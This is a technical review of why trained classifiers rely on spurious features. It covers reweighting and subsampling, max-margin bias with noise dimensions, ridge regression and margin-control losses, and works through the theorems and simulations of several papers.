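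### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting fails in the large-N model because of the shape of the loss. Multiplying an example's exponential loss by c gives

c e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log c)),

so a weight of 100 has the same effect as lowering that example's margin m by about 4.6. Because the margins keep growing on separable data, a fixed shift eventually makes no difference, and the weights converge in direction to the same max-margin classifier with or without reweighting.

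Subsampling discards majority examples until the groups are equal in size. This removes constraints from the max-margin problem, so it can change the solution. In the noise model, a classifier that uses only the background must now memorise half of the remaining data, whereas one that uses the invariant feature needs a smaller weight norm than before because the dataset is smaller.

On the celebrity faces, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on all of it. The average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. A strong penalty on the squared norm of the weights also improved the large reweighted models, because it stopped them from fitting every training example.

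Later work narrowed the gap between subsampling and reweighting. Idrissi and colleagues tuned both on Waterbirds, the faces and two text datasets, and chose the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.8% with subsampling, 78.4% with reweighting and 73.5% with ordinary training. With only weak regularisation and no early stopping, accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling and 12 for reweighting. This fits the theory, in which reweighting loses its effect only in the limit of long training. Early stopping also made reweighting resemble subsampling. They reweighted by sampling minority examples more often, and on the faces the best run had used only about 44% of the majority examples when it stopped.

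Both methods require group labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a signal that might help to find minority examples without them. In its simplified model, margin growth always slows early in training for majority examples, but can speed up for a minority example if its spurious component is strong enough.

Another option is to balance only the classes, since their labels are already known. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks and found that upweighting the smaller class, or sampling it more often, helped at first on the faces and on a dataset of online comments. With longer training, worst-group accuracy collapsed to roughly what it was without balancing. They suspect that the networks had overfitted the minority group within the smaller class. Discarding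 data from the larger class avoided the collapse but hurt performance on Waterbirds, where it removed most of the few landbirds photographed on water. They also found that larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy if the classes were suitably balanced, so the 2020 result about model size does not hold for all ways of training.

Practitioners who retrain only a network's last layer, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did, often use data that a linear classifier cannot separate. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that reweighting does work in this setting. They study imbalanced classes, not spurious features, using Gaussian data and squared loss. If the smaller class makes up a fraction π of the data and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight that equalises the two classes' errors is

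(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ),

provided that δ < 2π. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual choice would be a weight of 4, but this formula gives 7. In their model this weight also gives lower error than subsampling, which wastes data. As δ approaches 2π the required weight goes to infinity, and beyond that point no weight can equalise the errors. For fine-tuning whole networks the evidence still tends to favour balanced data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), in a short review, cites a finding that a small balanced dataset can produce a much more robust model than a large imbalanced one.

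### Fitting every example can rule out invariance

Subsampling can stop the max-margin classifier from relying on the spurious feature, but it discards training data. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no training rule can fit all the data without using the spurious feature.

In their model an input is

x = y μ_inv + y θ μ_sp + Gaussian noise,

where μ_inv and μ_sp are perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space. The number θ describes the environment. At θ = 1 the spurious direction agrees with the label, at θ = 0 it is uninformative, and at θ = −1 it is reversed. The training rule receives examples from two environments and knows which came from which. The robust error is the highest error over all θ between −1 and 1.

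Their theorem covers two training environments, each with more than 65 samples. One has θ = 1, and the other must not reverse the correlation too strongly. For any target error ε and any small enough required margin, measured relative to the size of the weights and inputs, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which three results each hold with a probability of at least 99%. First, a simple average of the labelled inputs separates the training data with the required margin. Second, a two-stage method achieves a robust error below ε. Third, any learned classifier that separates the training data with the required margin has a robust error of at least 1/2.

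To see why, suppose the two environments have θ = 1 and θ = 0. In a high enough dimension, the training examples provide the only useful information about μ_inv and μ_sp, so the classifier is effectively a weighted sum of labelled examples, Σ β_i y_i x_i. It can ignore μ_sp only if the coefficients β_i of the examples from the first environment sum to about zero. But an example's own noise provides most of its margin, so fitting all of those examples requires their coefficients to have a positive sum. The classifier therefore depends on μ_sp. If its output depends on μ_sp at least as much as on μ_inv, the two signals cancel at some θ between −1 and 0, where the classifier does no better than chance.

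The two-stage method trains a classifier for each environment on half the data. It then uses the other half to choose how much weight to give each classifier, requiring that positive examples receive the same average score in both environments. This second stage can't memorise because it fits only two numbers. In the example above, it gives nearly all the weight to the classifier from the environment where the spurious feature is uninformative.

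Wald and colleagues tested five existing methods for learning invariant classifiers in simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. The methods beat ordinary training in low dimensions but did about as badly as ordinary training once they could fit every example. On Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalise error rates across backgrounds stopped working at around 1,000 features, while the two-stage version reduced the gap in error rates by about 20% on average, whatever the number of features.

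This result is closer to the original puzzle than the noise model is. For small enough ε, the direction μ_inv would classify every training example correctly, but the training rule cannot identify it. However, the signal strengths and dimension in the theorem are chosen to suit the sample size, and the spurious signal is stronger than the invariant one. μ_inv is also drawn at random, so the training rule has no prior information about it, whereas a pretrained network might well provide some.

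### Exact features, but too few examples

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) study regression without noise. The target y = θ*·z and the spurious feature s = β*·z are both exact linear functions of the invariant features z, so s adds no information. There are fewer training examples than features, and of the models that fit the data exactly, they choose the one with the smallest norm.

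Suppose there are two invariant features, with y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example is z = (1, 0), which has s = 1 and y = 2. Without the spurious feature, the minimum-norm weights are (2, 0), with a squared norm of 4. If the model can use s, it can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, for a squared norm of 2. Splitting the weight between two features costs less than putting it all on one. The spurious weight in general is

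w = θ*ᵀΠβ* / (1 + β*ᵀΠβ*),

where Π is the projection onto the directions that the training examples span. The invariant features determine the target exactly, but the training data do not determine the weights.

Using s can even improve accuracy. In the example, using s gives z₂ an implicit weight of α, and the true weight is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, this is closer to 2 than the zero weight the model would otherwise give z₂. Removing a spurious feature can also shift reliance onto another. With two spurious features that both equal 1 in the training example, each gets a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. Balancing the data so that s and y are uncorrelated is not enough to prevent reliance on s, because w also depends on how the invariant features vary across the examples.

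In one experiment, Khani and Liang placed two handwritten digits side by side and trained a small network to identify the left one. They also gave the network the right digit's label, which matched the left digit's label in about 90% of cases. With 1,000 training examples, removing the right digit's label from the input raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53.4% to 64.1%, but lowered average accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. The difference between the models with and without it shrank as the training set grew, as expected if the difference is caused by directions that the data do not cover.

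### Regression with enough data

With more examples than features, least squares behaves differently. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) also make the target a linear function of the invariant features, but add random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the invariant ones, and no feature is an exact linear function of the others. To measure reliance on the spurious features, they keep an example's spurious features and replace its invariant features with independent ones. They calculate the covariance C between the model's output on this mixture and the original target. A model that ignores the spurious features has C = 0.

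The ordinary least-squares solution equals the true weights plus an error that comes only from the noise in the target. The true weights on the spurious features are zero and the error averages to zero, so the expected value of C is zero. On average, the model learns no spurious correlation, however strongly the features are correlated.

Ridge regression changes this by adding a penalty of λ times the squared norm of the weights. Suppose one invariant and one spurious feature each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the true weights are (1, 0). With plenty of data, a penalty of λ = 0.1 changes the weights to about (0.81, 0.14), and C becomes 0.11. As in Khani and Liang's example, sharing the weight between correlated features reduces the norm. A very large penalty shrinks all the weights and brings C back toward zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under some conditions on the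 data, the λ with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where C is positive and still increasing with λ, so tuning λ for average accuracy introduces some reliance on the spurious features.

Overparameterisation has the same effect as a penalty. The analysis uses a model that passes the inputs through a large number of fixed random nonlinear features and trains only the output weights. Even with no explicit penalty, the model's predictions approach those of ridge regression with a positive λ. The nonlinear part of the random features behaves like separate noise for each example, and the size of the effective penalty depends on how nonlinear the features are. In simulations, C was clearly positive with tanh, a standard activation function, and close to zero with a nearly linear one.

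The noise dimensions in the 2020 model would act in the same way under squared loss. Suppose the ordinary features leave an error r_i on example i. Correcting it through the example's noise vector adds r_i²/σ_noise² to the squared norm, so the minimum-norm solution minimises

‖w‖² + Σ r_i²/σ_noise²,

where w contains only the weights on the ordinary features. This is ridge regression with λ = σ_noise²/n. Room to memorise relaxes the pressure to fit the data with the ordinary features, and the preference for small weights then has more influence over which of them the model uses.

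The two papers still seem to disagree about regularisation, which improves worst-group error in one and creates spurious reliance in the other, but they use different losses. Least squares has a finite solution when there are more examples than features, so a penalty moves the weights away from it. Logistic loss on separable data has no finite solution, and a strong penalty stops the model from fitting every example, so reweighting can work again.

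In the 2020 model, the invariant feature is a noisy measurement of the label, so the background adds information about the label, whereas in Bombari and Mondelli's model the noise is in the target, and the spurious features add no information about the target once the invariant ones are known. The measures also differ: C is how strongly the output varies with the spurious features, while worst-group error is based on wrong classifications. A model can have a positive C and still classify every example correctly, and shrinking all its weights lowers C without changing any classification.

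### Patterns that appear in a handful of examples

A network can learn a spurious feature that appears in very few training examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or faint random noise, to a few training images from one class. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. For the strongest random pattern, altering one to three of the 50,000 or more training images was enough to raise this count significantly. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further when about 10 to 100 training images were altered, while accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. In a similar test with natural photographs, ten examples of a new context, such as autumn scenery, had a significant effect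 in five of nine trials.

These datasets contain no minority group, because the pattern never appears with another label. As in the four-point dataset without its minority examples, using the pattern is an easy way to fit the images that contain it. Unlike the noise in the 2020 model, the pattern can appear again at test time.

Yang and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a linear regression model, where the effect jumps almost as soon as the fraction of altered examples rises above zero, provided the pattern is strong relative to the noise around it. Penalising the squared weights reduced the effect in both the linear model and the networks but did not remove it. This is compatible with Bombari and Mondelli's result. In their model, the data vary enough to determine that the spurious features should get no weight, and the penalty moves the solution away from that answer. When only a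 few examples contain a pattern, its weight depends only on those examples, and a penalty shrinks it without worsening the overall fit much. Yang and colleagues also found that networks with more parameters did not always learn rare patterns more easily.

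## Max-margin bias without excess parameters

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that a model can prefer the spurious feature even when it has fewer parameters than training examples, where memorisation seems less of a concern. This can happen in logistic regression with a thousand examples and a few hundred inputs, they argue, even if one of the inputs is the label itself. They trace the preference to margin maximisation.

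In their linear perception task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The background z, also +1 or −1, agrees with the label with probability ρ. The classifier receives the vector

x = (Bz, y, δ),

where B is a constant greater than 1 and δ contains d − 2 independent standard normal values that have nothing to do with the label. Call the weights on the three parts w_sp, w_inv and w_noise. Setting w_inv to 1 and everything else to 0 gives every example a margin of exactly 1, in training and at test. The invariant feature is equally clear in every example, so the task has no counterpart to the half-hidden cows that produced geometric skew.

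Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with d = 300, B = 10 and ρ = 0.9, and tested it on data with ρ = 0.1. After 50,000 epochs, the model classified every training example correctly and its loss was around 10⁻⁹. Its test accuracy was below 40%, which is worse than guessing. It was right on about 90% of new majority examples and about 30% of new minority examples. A two-layer network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples with d = 100, also had a test accuracy below 40%.

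The linear model fits the minority training examples, even though the background predicts the wrong label for them, but it fails on new minority examples. It must therefore be using the noise values to fit the training examples. It can do this with fewer weights than examples because it has to memorise only the hundred or so examples on which the background is wrong.

### The theorem and its proof

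Let k be the number of minority examples among the n training examples. Theorem 1 states that there are positive constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that the max-margin classifier satisfies B·w_sp > w_inv, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), under four conditions:

- n > N₀
- 0 < k < n/10
- d ≥ C₁ k log(3n)
- B > C₂ √(d/k)

The conclusion means that the background changes the output more than the invariant feature does. On a new minority example the two features push the output in opposite directions, so the margin averages w_inv − B·w_sp, which is negative, and the noise is as likely to raise it as to lower it. The classifier therefore gets at most half of new minority examples right. A positive w_sp alone would not imply such low accuracy. In one of the paper's runs, with d = 200, the model gave the background some weight and still scored 100% at test.

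Nothing in the conditions requires d to exceed n. Corollary 1 sets d = τn, with τ between 0 and 1, so that there are fewer weights than examples. For n > N₀, the conclusion still holds as long as

k < n · min{1/10, τ/(C₁ log 3n)}.

The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest norm, so the proof compares the smallest norm possible for a classifier that favours the background with the smallest possible for one that favours the invariant feature.

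Start with a classifier that gives the invariant feature no weight. A weight of 1/B on the first coordinate gives each majority example a margin of 1 and each minority example a margin of −1. To repair the minority, set

w_noise = γ Σ y_j δ_j,

where the sum runs over the k minority examples. Each minority example's own noise vector appears in this sum and has a squared length of about d, so the example's margin rises by about γd. A majority example's noise vector does not appear in the sum. Its inner products with the k vectors that do appear are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel, leaving a disturbance of about γ√(kd). For a fixed minority, then, the benefit grows in proportion to d and the disturbance only in proportion to √d. With γ = 2/d, every minority margin rises from −1 to about 1, while majority margins shift by only about 2√(k/d). The squared norm is roughly

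4k/d + 1/B².

The full proof makes both sets of weights slightly larger to cover the disturbance.

Now take any classifier with w_inv ≥ B·w_sp. Pick the k minority examples and 9k majority examples, which is possible because k < n/10, and average their margins. The background agrees with the label in nine cases out of ten, so it contributes 0.8B·w_sp to the average, which is at most 0.8w_inv. The average of the 10k noise vectors, with labels folded in, has a length of about √(d/10k). Every margin is at least 1, so the average is too:

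1 ≤ 1.8 w_inv + ‖w_noise‖ √(d/10k).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared norm is at least 1/(3.24 + d/10k), which is close to 10k/d when d is far larger than k. Puli and colleagues reach essentially the same bound through convex duality.

The max-margin classifier therefore favours the background if 4k/d + 1/B² is less than 10k/d, which means B must be greater than about 0.4√(d/k). Allowing for random fluctuations raises the constant C₂ to about 0.69. A classifier that favours the invariant feature needs a larger norm, because it must either use a large w_inv or also memorise majority examples, which are at least nine times as numerous as minority ones. This is geometric skew again, but here the norm grows with the size of the group because each new example brings new noise.

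### Does the theorem explain the simulation?

With k about 100 and d = 300, √(d/k) is about 1.7, so B = 10 easily meets the condition on scale. But the constants in the proof make C₁ about 5.6 million, so with 1,000 examples and a minority of 100, the theorem requires d to be at least about 4.5 billion. The corollary allows even a single minority example only if n exceeds 100 million. Whatever the constants, it also can't cover a fixed correlation as the dataset grows, because the minority share it allows shrinks like 1/log(3n).

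Constants in proofs of this kind are usually far from the best possible, so the effect could well appear at much smaller d. But the construction in the proof also fails in the simulation. There, 4k/d is 1.33, which exceeds the squared norm of 1 required when using the invariant feature alone. The majority margins are also disturbed by about 1.15, which is more than the margin of 1 they get from the background.

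The noise is Gaussian, which makes a sharper calculation possible. Let a = w_inv + B·w_sp and b = w_inv − B·w_sp be the margins that the two features give to majority and minority examples. Let r be the length of w_noise, and let F(t) be the average of max(0, t + g)² when g is standard normal. For large samples, Gordon's comparison inequality, a standard result about Gaussian matrices, implies that some w_noise of length r can bring every margin up to 1 if

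(n − k) F((1 − a)/r) + k F((1 − b)/r) < d − 2,

and that none can if the inequality is reversed. Minimising w_inv² + w_sp² + r² under this condition gives the max-margin classifier. With the simulation's values, the minimum is at w_inv ≈ 0.99 and B·w_sp ≈ 0.09, and such a classifier would get nearly every test example right.

The max-margin classifier therefore does not cause the low test accuracy, and the training run most likely had not converged to it. Gradient descent converges to that classifier very slowly, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) also notes. The optimiser may matter too, since Puli and colleagues used a variant of AdamW, a relative of Adam, with a penalty on the squared weights.

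That variant supports the theorem better than the original simulation. It had d = 800 and n = 1,000, and its penalty of 10⁻⁸ was so small that the solution should lie close to the max-margin direction. Test accuracy was about 50%, close to the 51% given by the calculation above, where w_inv ≈ 0.56 and B·w_sp ≈ 0.62. So a linear model with fewer weights than examples can have a max-margin solution that favours the background. But when the minority is 10% of 1,000 examples, this happens only above roughly 750 dimensions. Stronger penalties lowered test accuracy below that of the unpenalised model.

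### Scale and noise

The result depends on the background's large scale. If B were 1, relying on the background would require as large a weight norm as relying on y, and memorising the minority would increase the norm further. Rescaling the inputs to equal variance would remove the background's advantage.

It also depends on the noise. Without δ, the inputs are the four points analysed at the start, and the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight however large B is.

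Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a version of this four-point dataset with both features coded as 0 or 1. They noted that gradient descent is biased towards the classifier that uses only the invariant feature. Puli and colleagues cite this analysis as reaching the opposite conclusion to theirs because it left out noise dimensions. The two results are compatible, since each is correct for its own dataset. Ahuja and colleagues also say in a footnote that a max-margin classifier solves this example but not the general problem. In their broader theorems, ordinary training is among the methods that fail. Any classifier with the lowest possible training error counts as a solution in those theorems, and in the four-point dataset that includes every classifier with w_inv > |w_sp|.

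Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested the role of noise. In their simulation, the spurious feature was five times the scale of the invariant one and agreed with the label in 90% of training examples. With almost no noise, the model relied on the spurious feature at first, then switched to the invariant one as it fitted the minority. With noise, it memorised the minority and never switched. They also state a theorem covering both cases, but its conditions for failure look too weak. The conditions require the number of noise dimensions, d, to be much larger than log n, but d noise dimensions can't memorise a minority of more than about 2d examples.

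Their evidence from real images is indirect but fits the same account. They estimated how much the prediction of a network trained on Waterbirds for each training image depended on having that image in the training set. The dependence was stronger for minority images, as expected if the network had memorised them.

### Uniform margins

The max-margin problem requires every margin to be at least 1 but allows margins to differ. The classifier built in the proof relies on this, because its noise weights change each majority margin by a different amount. Puli and colleagues therefore ask what happens if all the margins have to be equal.

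Their Theorem 2 covers linear classifiers that give every training example the same margin b > 0. If d < n, then with probability 1 the only such classifier has w_inv = b and all other weights equal to zero. Setting every margin equal to b gives n linear equations in d unknowns, and these weights satisfy all of them. As long as both groups are present, the random noise values make the equations full rank with probability 1, so the solution is unique. If d > n, there are many solutions, and the theorem does not determine which one training would find.

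Ordinary logistic loss doesn't push towards equal margins, because it keeps falling as a margin grows. Puli and colleagues propose four "margin-control" losses that fall until the margin reaches some target and then rise:

- The first replaces the margin m in the logistic loss with m(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and T is a constant. This quantity peaks at m ≈ 1.28T, so the loss is lowest there.
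- The second replaces m with 2u − m once m passes a threshold u, so that the loss curve turns back on itself.
- The third adds a penalty of λ log(1 + f²), where f is the model's output.
- The fourth adds λf², a penalty known as spectral decoupling.

In the simulation with d = 300, these losses brought test accuracy to 100% or close to it within 5,000 passes. Since the max-margin classifier should also do well there, part of the benefit is probably speed. Ahuja and colleagues proved a similar gain in speed for their two-feature example when they penalised the variance of the output, which equals the average of f² when the outputs average to zero. With a 90% correlation in training, the penalty can bring |w_sp/w_inv| down to 0.001 by a time when the ratio is still at least 0.09 under ordinary training.

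Puli and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA (celebrity faces) and CivilComments (online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, where mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature). They compared their losses with two methods that first train an ordinary model and use it to guess which examples belong to the minority. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives those examples more weight when training a second model. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) trains the second model to represent examples of the same class similarly across the guessed groups.

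The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The first figure in each cell is for tuning on validation data with group labels, and the second is for tuning with class labels only.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| CnC | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
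| Margin control (range of four losses) | 79.4–82.8 / 70.3–76.7 | 75.9–80.5 / 74.5–78.7 | 67.8–69.9 / 65.6–67.8 |

All four losses beat ordinary training on every dataset, although each figure averages only two runs. The comparison with JTT is less certain, because Bayat and colleagues list JTT's original scores as 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, well above what Puli and colleagues obtained in their own runs. Theorem 2 doesn't explain the improvements, because these networks have far more parameters than training examples. The invariant feature also doesn't perfectly predict the label in CelebA, where Puli and colleagues found blond people labelled as not blond.

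Puli and colleagues also found that ordinary training is sensitive to its settings. On CelebA, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay (which shrinks the weights a little at each step). Ordinary training exceeded 60% worst-group accuracy with only two of the eight, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight. The best ordinary run used relatively large values of both settings, and its loss stayed near 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. They suggest that such settings keep the margins from growing, much as margin control does.

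Equal margins are a good target only if the invariant feature has the same size in every example. In the earlier dataset with two points per class, the max-margin weights already make all the margins equal but still rely on the background.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, make a more general version of this objection. They prove that as λ grows, the boundary a linear network learns with the λf² penalty approaches the one it would learn with squared loss. In their model the examples form Gaussian clusters. If the cluster means are perpendicular, squared loss gives the direction of a cluster that holds a share π of the data a weight of size

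π‖μ‖ / (σ² + π‖μ‖²),

where μ is the cluster's mean and σ² is the average variance within clusters. For means of length 1 and σ² = 1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. With σ² = 0.01 the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. The larger cluster dominates only when examples vary within clusters, and in that case a strong penalty on the output does not remove the imbalance. In a two-dimensional test with a small nonlinear network, λ = 1 was enough to bring the boundary to the squared-loss one.

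Lim and colleagues conclude that max-margin bias cannot be the only cause of reliance on spurious features. Puli and colleagues' task avoids this reliance under squared loss because its invariant coordinate is always exactly +1 or −1. Squared loss can fit that coordinate perfectly and, when there are more examples than weights, gives the background no weight.

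## Statistical skew: what early gradients leave behind

The max-margin classifier for the four points (±1, ±B) gives the background no weight, but one trained by gradient descent for a finite time may still give it some. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these points with logistic loss and found that the background's share of the weights seemed to stall, at a higher level when the background agreed with the label more often. They attribute this to statistical skew, the imbalance in group sizes that pushes early gradients toward the spurious feature regardless of the data's geometry.

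### The four points after a finite time

Take B = 1 and the exponential loss. If a share p of the examples belongs to the majority group, the average loss is

L = p e^(−(w_inv + w_sp)) + (1 − p) e^(−(w_inv − w_sp)).

Both weights start at zero, so every example initially has the same loss and contributes a gradient of the same size. Every example's contribution increases w_inv. The majority, a fraction p of the examples, increases w_sp, while the minority decreases it, so the first step goes in the direction (1, 2p − 1). With p = 0.9 this is (1, 0.8), so the classifier starts by giving landscape 80% as much weight as shape.

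The rest of the training path has an exact solution if the steps are small. Let t be the number of steps times the learning rate, and let m_maj = w_inv + w_sp and m_min = w_inv − w_sp be the margins of the two groups. Then

dm_maj/dt = 2p e^(−m_maj) and dm_min/dt = 2(1 − p) e^(−m_min),

and so

m_maj = ln(1 + 2pt) and m_min = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The invariant weight is half the sum of these margins, and the spurious weight is half their difference. For large t,

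w_inv ≈ ln(2√(p(1 − p)) t) and w_sp ≈ ½ ln(p/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.9, the spurious weight settles at about 1.10 while the invariant weight grows like ln(0.6t):

| t | w_inv | w_sp | w_sp / w_inv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10³ | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 10⁶ | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The ratio reaches 0.01 only near t = 10⁴⁸. At the learning rate of 0.001 that Nagarajan and colleagues used, even t = 10³ takes a million steps. Logistic loss gives almost the same ratio at t = 10³.

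Nagarajan and colleagues describe the early gradients as absorbing the spurious correlation and the later ones as too small to remove it quickly. In the exact solution, the later gradients never remove any of it. The spurious weight rises throughout training, and the ratio falls only because the invariant weight keeps growing. To see why, factor the loss:

L = e^(−w_inv) [p e^(−w_sp) + (1 − p) e^(w_sp)].

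The bracket is the loss of a classifier that uses only the background, and it is smallest at w_sp = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). The invariant weight changes how fast w_sp approaches this value but not the value itself. At this value, each minority example has nine times the loss of a majority example, but there are nine times as many majority examples, so the two groups' gradients on w_sp cancel. Relying on the background also slows the invariant weight's growth, which would otherwise follow ln(1 + t). This is a mild case of gradient starvation, in which one feature reduces the learning signal for another.

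### Bounds for other datasets

The 1/ln t rate of convergence from Soudry and colleagues does not depend on how strong the spurious correlation is. Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues adds that dependence. In its informal version, the background's contribution to the output, relative to that of the invariant features, satisfies

Ω( ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t ) ≤ B w_sp(t) / |w_inv(t)·x_inv| ≤ O( ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t ),

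where Ω and O hide constant factors. Both bounds are zero when p = 1/2. As p approaches 1, the numerator of the upper bound grows without limit, while that of the lower bound approaches ln 2.

The theorem covers any task that meets the five constraints, including tasks with many invariant features. It assumes exponential loss, very small steps and weights that start at zero. It also requires the invariant features to have exactly the same distribution in the majority and minority examples of the training set, which rules out geometric skew. Random samples almost never meet this last condition.

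The loss factors as before under these assumptions, so B w_sp cannot exceed ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). The theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that, for large t, the invariant part of the output lies between ½ ln(1 + t) and 2M ln(1 + t), where M is the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives any training example. Dividing the limit on B w_sp by the smaller of these values gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, Nagarajan and colleagues show that w_sp eventually passes a fixed positive level that depends on p, B and M. The guarantee is weaker when M is large, that is, when some examples are much easier than others.

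For the four points with B = 1, they also give bounds without hidden constants. When t is at least 1,

ln[(1 + 2p)/(3 − 2p)] / ln(1 + 3t) ≤ w_sp/w_inv ≤ ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln(1 + 2t).

With p = 0.9 and t = 10³, the ratio must lie between 0.11 and 0.29, and the exact value is 0.17.

### When the leftover weight changes a prediction

In the four-point example, the leftover spurious weight causes no errors. The minority margin, ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t), is positive as soon as training begins, so the classifier gets all four points right. Reversing the background of a test example turns it into another of these four points, so the classifier becomes less confident but its prediction stays the same.

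The classifier makes an error at test if the background disagrees with the label and its size exceeds w_inv/w_sp. With p = 0.9, the background must be about 6 times as large as any in training at t = 10³, and about 12 times as large at t = 10⁶. The constraints allow such a shift because they limit the background to two values only during training.

A larger background scale during training can also cause errors, at least for a while. For general B, the first gradient is (1, (2p − 1)B). The background's contribution to the margin includes another factor of B, so the minority margin initially changes at the rate

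1 − B²(2p − 1).

If B²(2p − 1) is greater than 1, the minority examples start by moving to the wrong side of the boundary. With p = 0.9 this happens when B exceeds about 1.12. It can't happen when B = 1, because 2p − 1 is less than 1.

These errors do not last long if the steps are small. However large B is, B w_sp stays below ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). When p = 0.9, this bound is 1.10, and the invariant weight is always at least ln(1 + 0.6t), which reaches 1.10 at t = 3.3. After that, the classifier gets every minority example right. The same point comes at about t = 45 for p = 0.99 and about t = 480 for p = 0.999.

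The early errors can matter more if the classifier has another way to fit the minority. In Puli and colleagues' linear simulation, B²(2p − 1) was 80. Their classifier probably relied on the background first and then used the noise values to memorise the minority, which would help explain why its test accuracy was so far below the max-margin solution's.

### Feature strength and the early minority loss

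*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* derives a condition of the same kind for very wide networks. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a similarity function that describes a wide network whose weights barely move. Training such a network is equivalent to training a linear model on fixed features. The analysis assumes that the network has separate parameters for the invariant and spurious features, and that the similarity between examples i and j is

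K(i, j) = β_inv y_i y_j + β_sp a_i a_j,

where y is the label, a is the background (+1 or −1), and the two β values are the strengths of the features.

The network's output is zero on average at the start. Under logistic loss, each example then pulls with an average strength of 1/2 toward its own label, and the output on example j changes at a rate equal to the average of ½ K(i, j) y_i over all training examples i. Since y_i² = 1 and the average of a_i y_i is 2p − 1, this rate is

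½ β_inv y_j + ½ β_sp (2p − 1) a_j.

On a minority example a_j = −y_j, so the expected margin changes at the rate ½[β_inv − β_sp(2p − 1)]. If

β_sp(2p − 1) > β_inv,

the margin becomes negative and the loss at that margin rises above ln 2, its value at a margin of zero. The loss on majority examples falls during the same period. The theorem guarantees that such a period exists but does not say how long it lasts.

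For the four points, a linear model with inputs y and Ba has β_inv = 1 and β_sp = B², so the condition becomes B²(2p − 1) > 1, which matches the earlier result. The theorem's derivation is correct, but the paper's own simulation is less consistent with the theorem. The simulation trains a linear model on the inputs (β_inv y, β_sp a), and the paper reports that the peak minority loss follows the condition above. For those inputs, however, the strengths in the kernel are the squares of the β values, so the threshold should be β_sp²(2p − 1) = β_inv². With β_inv = 1 and p = 0.6, the minority loss should start rising when β_sp passes 2.2, rather than the 5 given by the unsquared condition.

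In a second version of the analysis, each example has its own feature strengths, which here play the role of input scales. The loss on a minority example k rises at the start if

β_sp,k / β_inv,k > (sum of all β_inv) / (sum of β_sp over the majority − sum of β_sp over the minority).

The classifier can therefore get worse on a half-hidden cow on sand while improving on a clearly visible one. If all examples have the same strengths, this reduces to the squared condition.

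The paper also followed a ResNet-50 during training on Waterbirds and measured its output on the bird alone and on the background alone. For landbirds on land, the background output settled much earlier than the bird output. This fits the theory, but one dataset can't separate the effect of the background's strength from the effect of its correlation with the label. The kernel analysis also leaves out changes in the features. These changes matter in results such as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), where the spurious feature grows exponentially fast in an early phase.

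### Duplicating the majority

In most datasets, a larger majority group creates both geometric and statistical skew. Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two effects by copying majority examples, which adds to the gradient but leaves the margin constraints unchanged.

One experiment used two versions of each of 30,000 MNIST digits, one with a background that agreed with the label and one with a background that disagreed. These 60,000 images formed a control set with neither skew. A second set of 330,000 images added duplicates of the images whose backgrounds agreed with the label, so that they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. A fully connected network trained on the second set lost more accuracy than one trained on the control set when the background's scale and its correlation with the label changed at test time.

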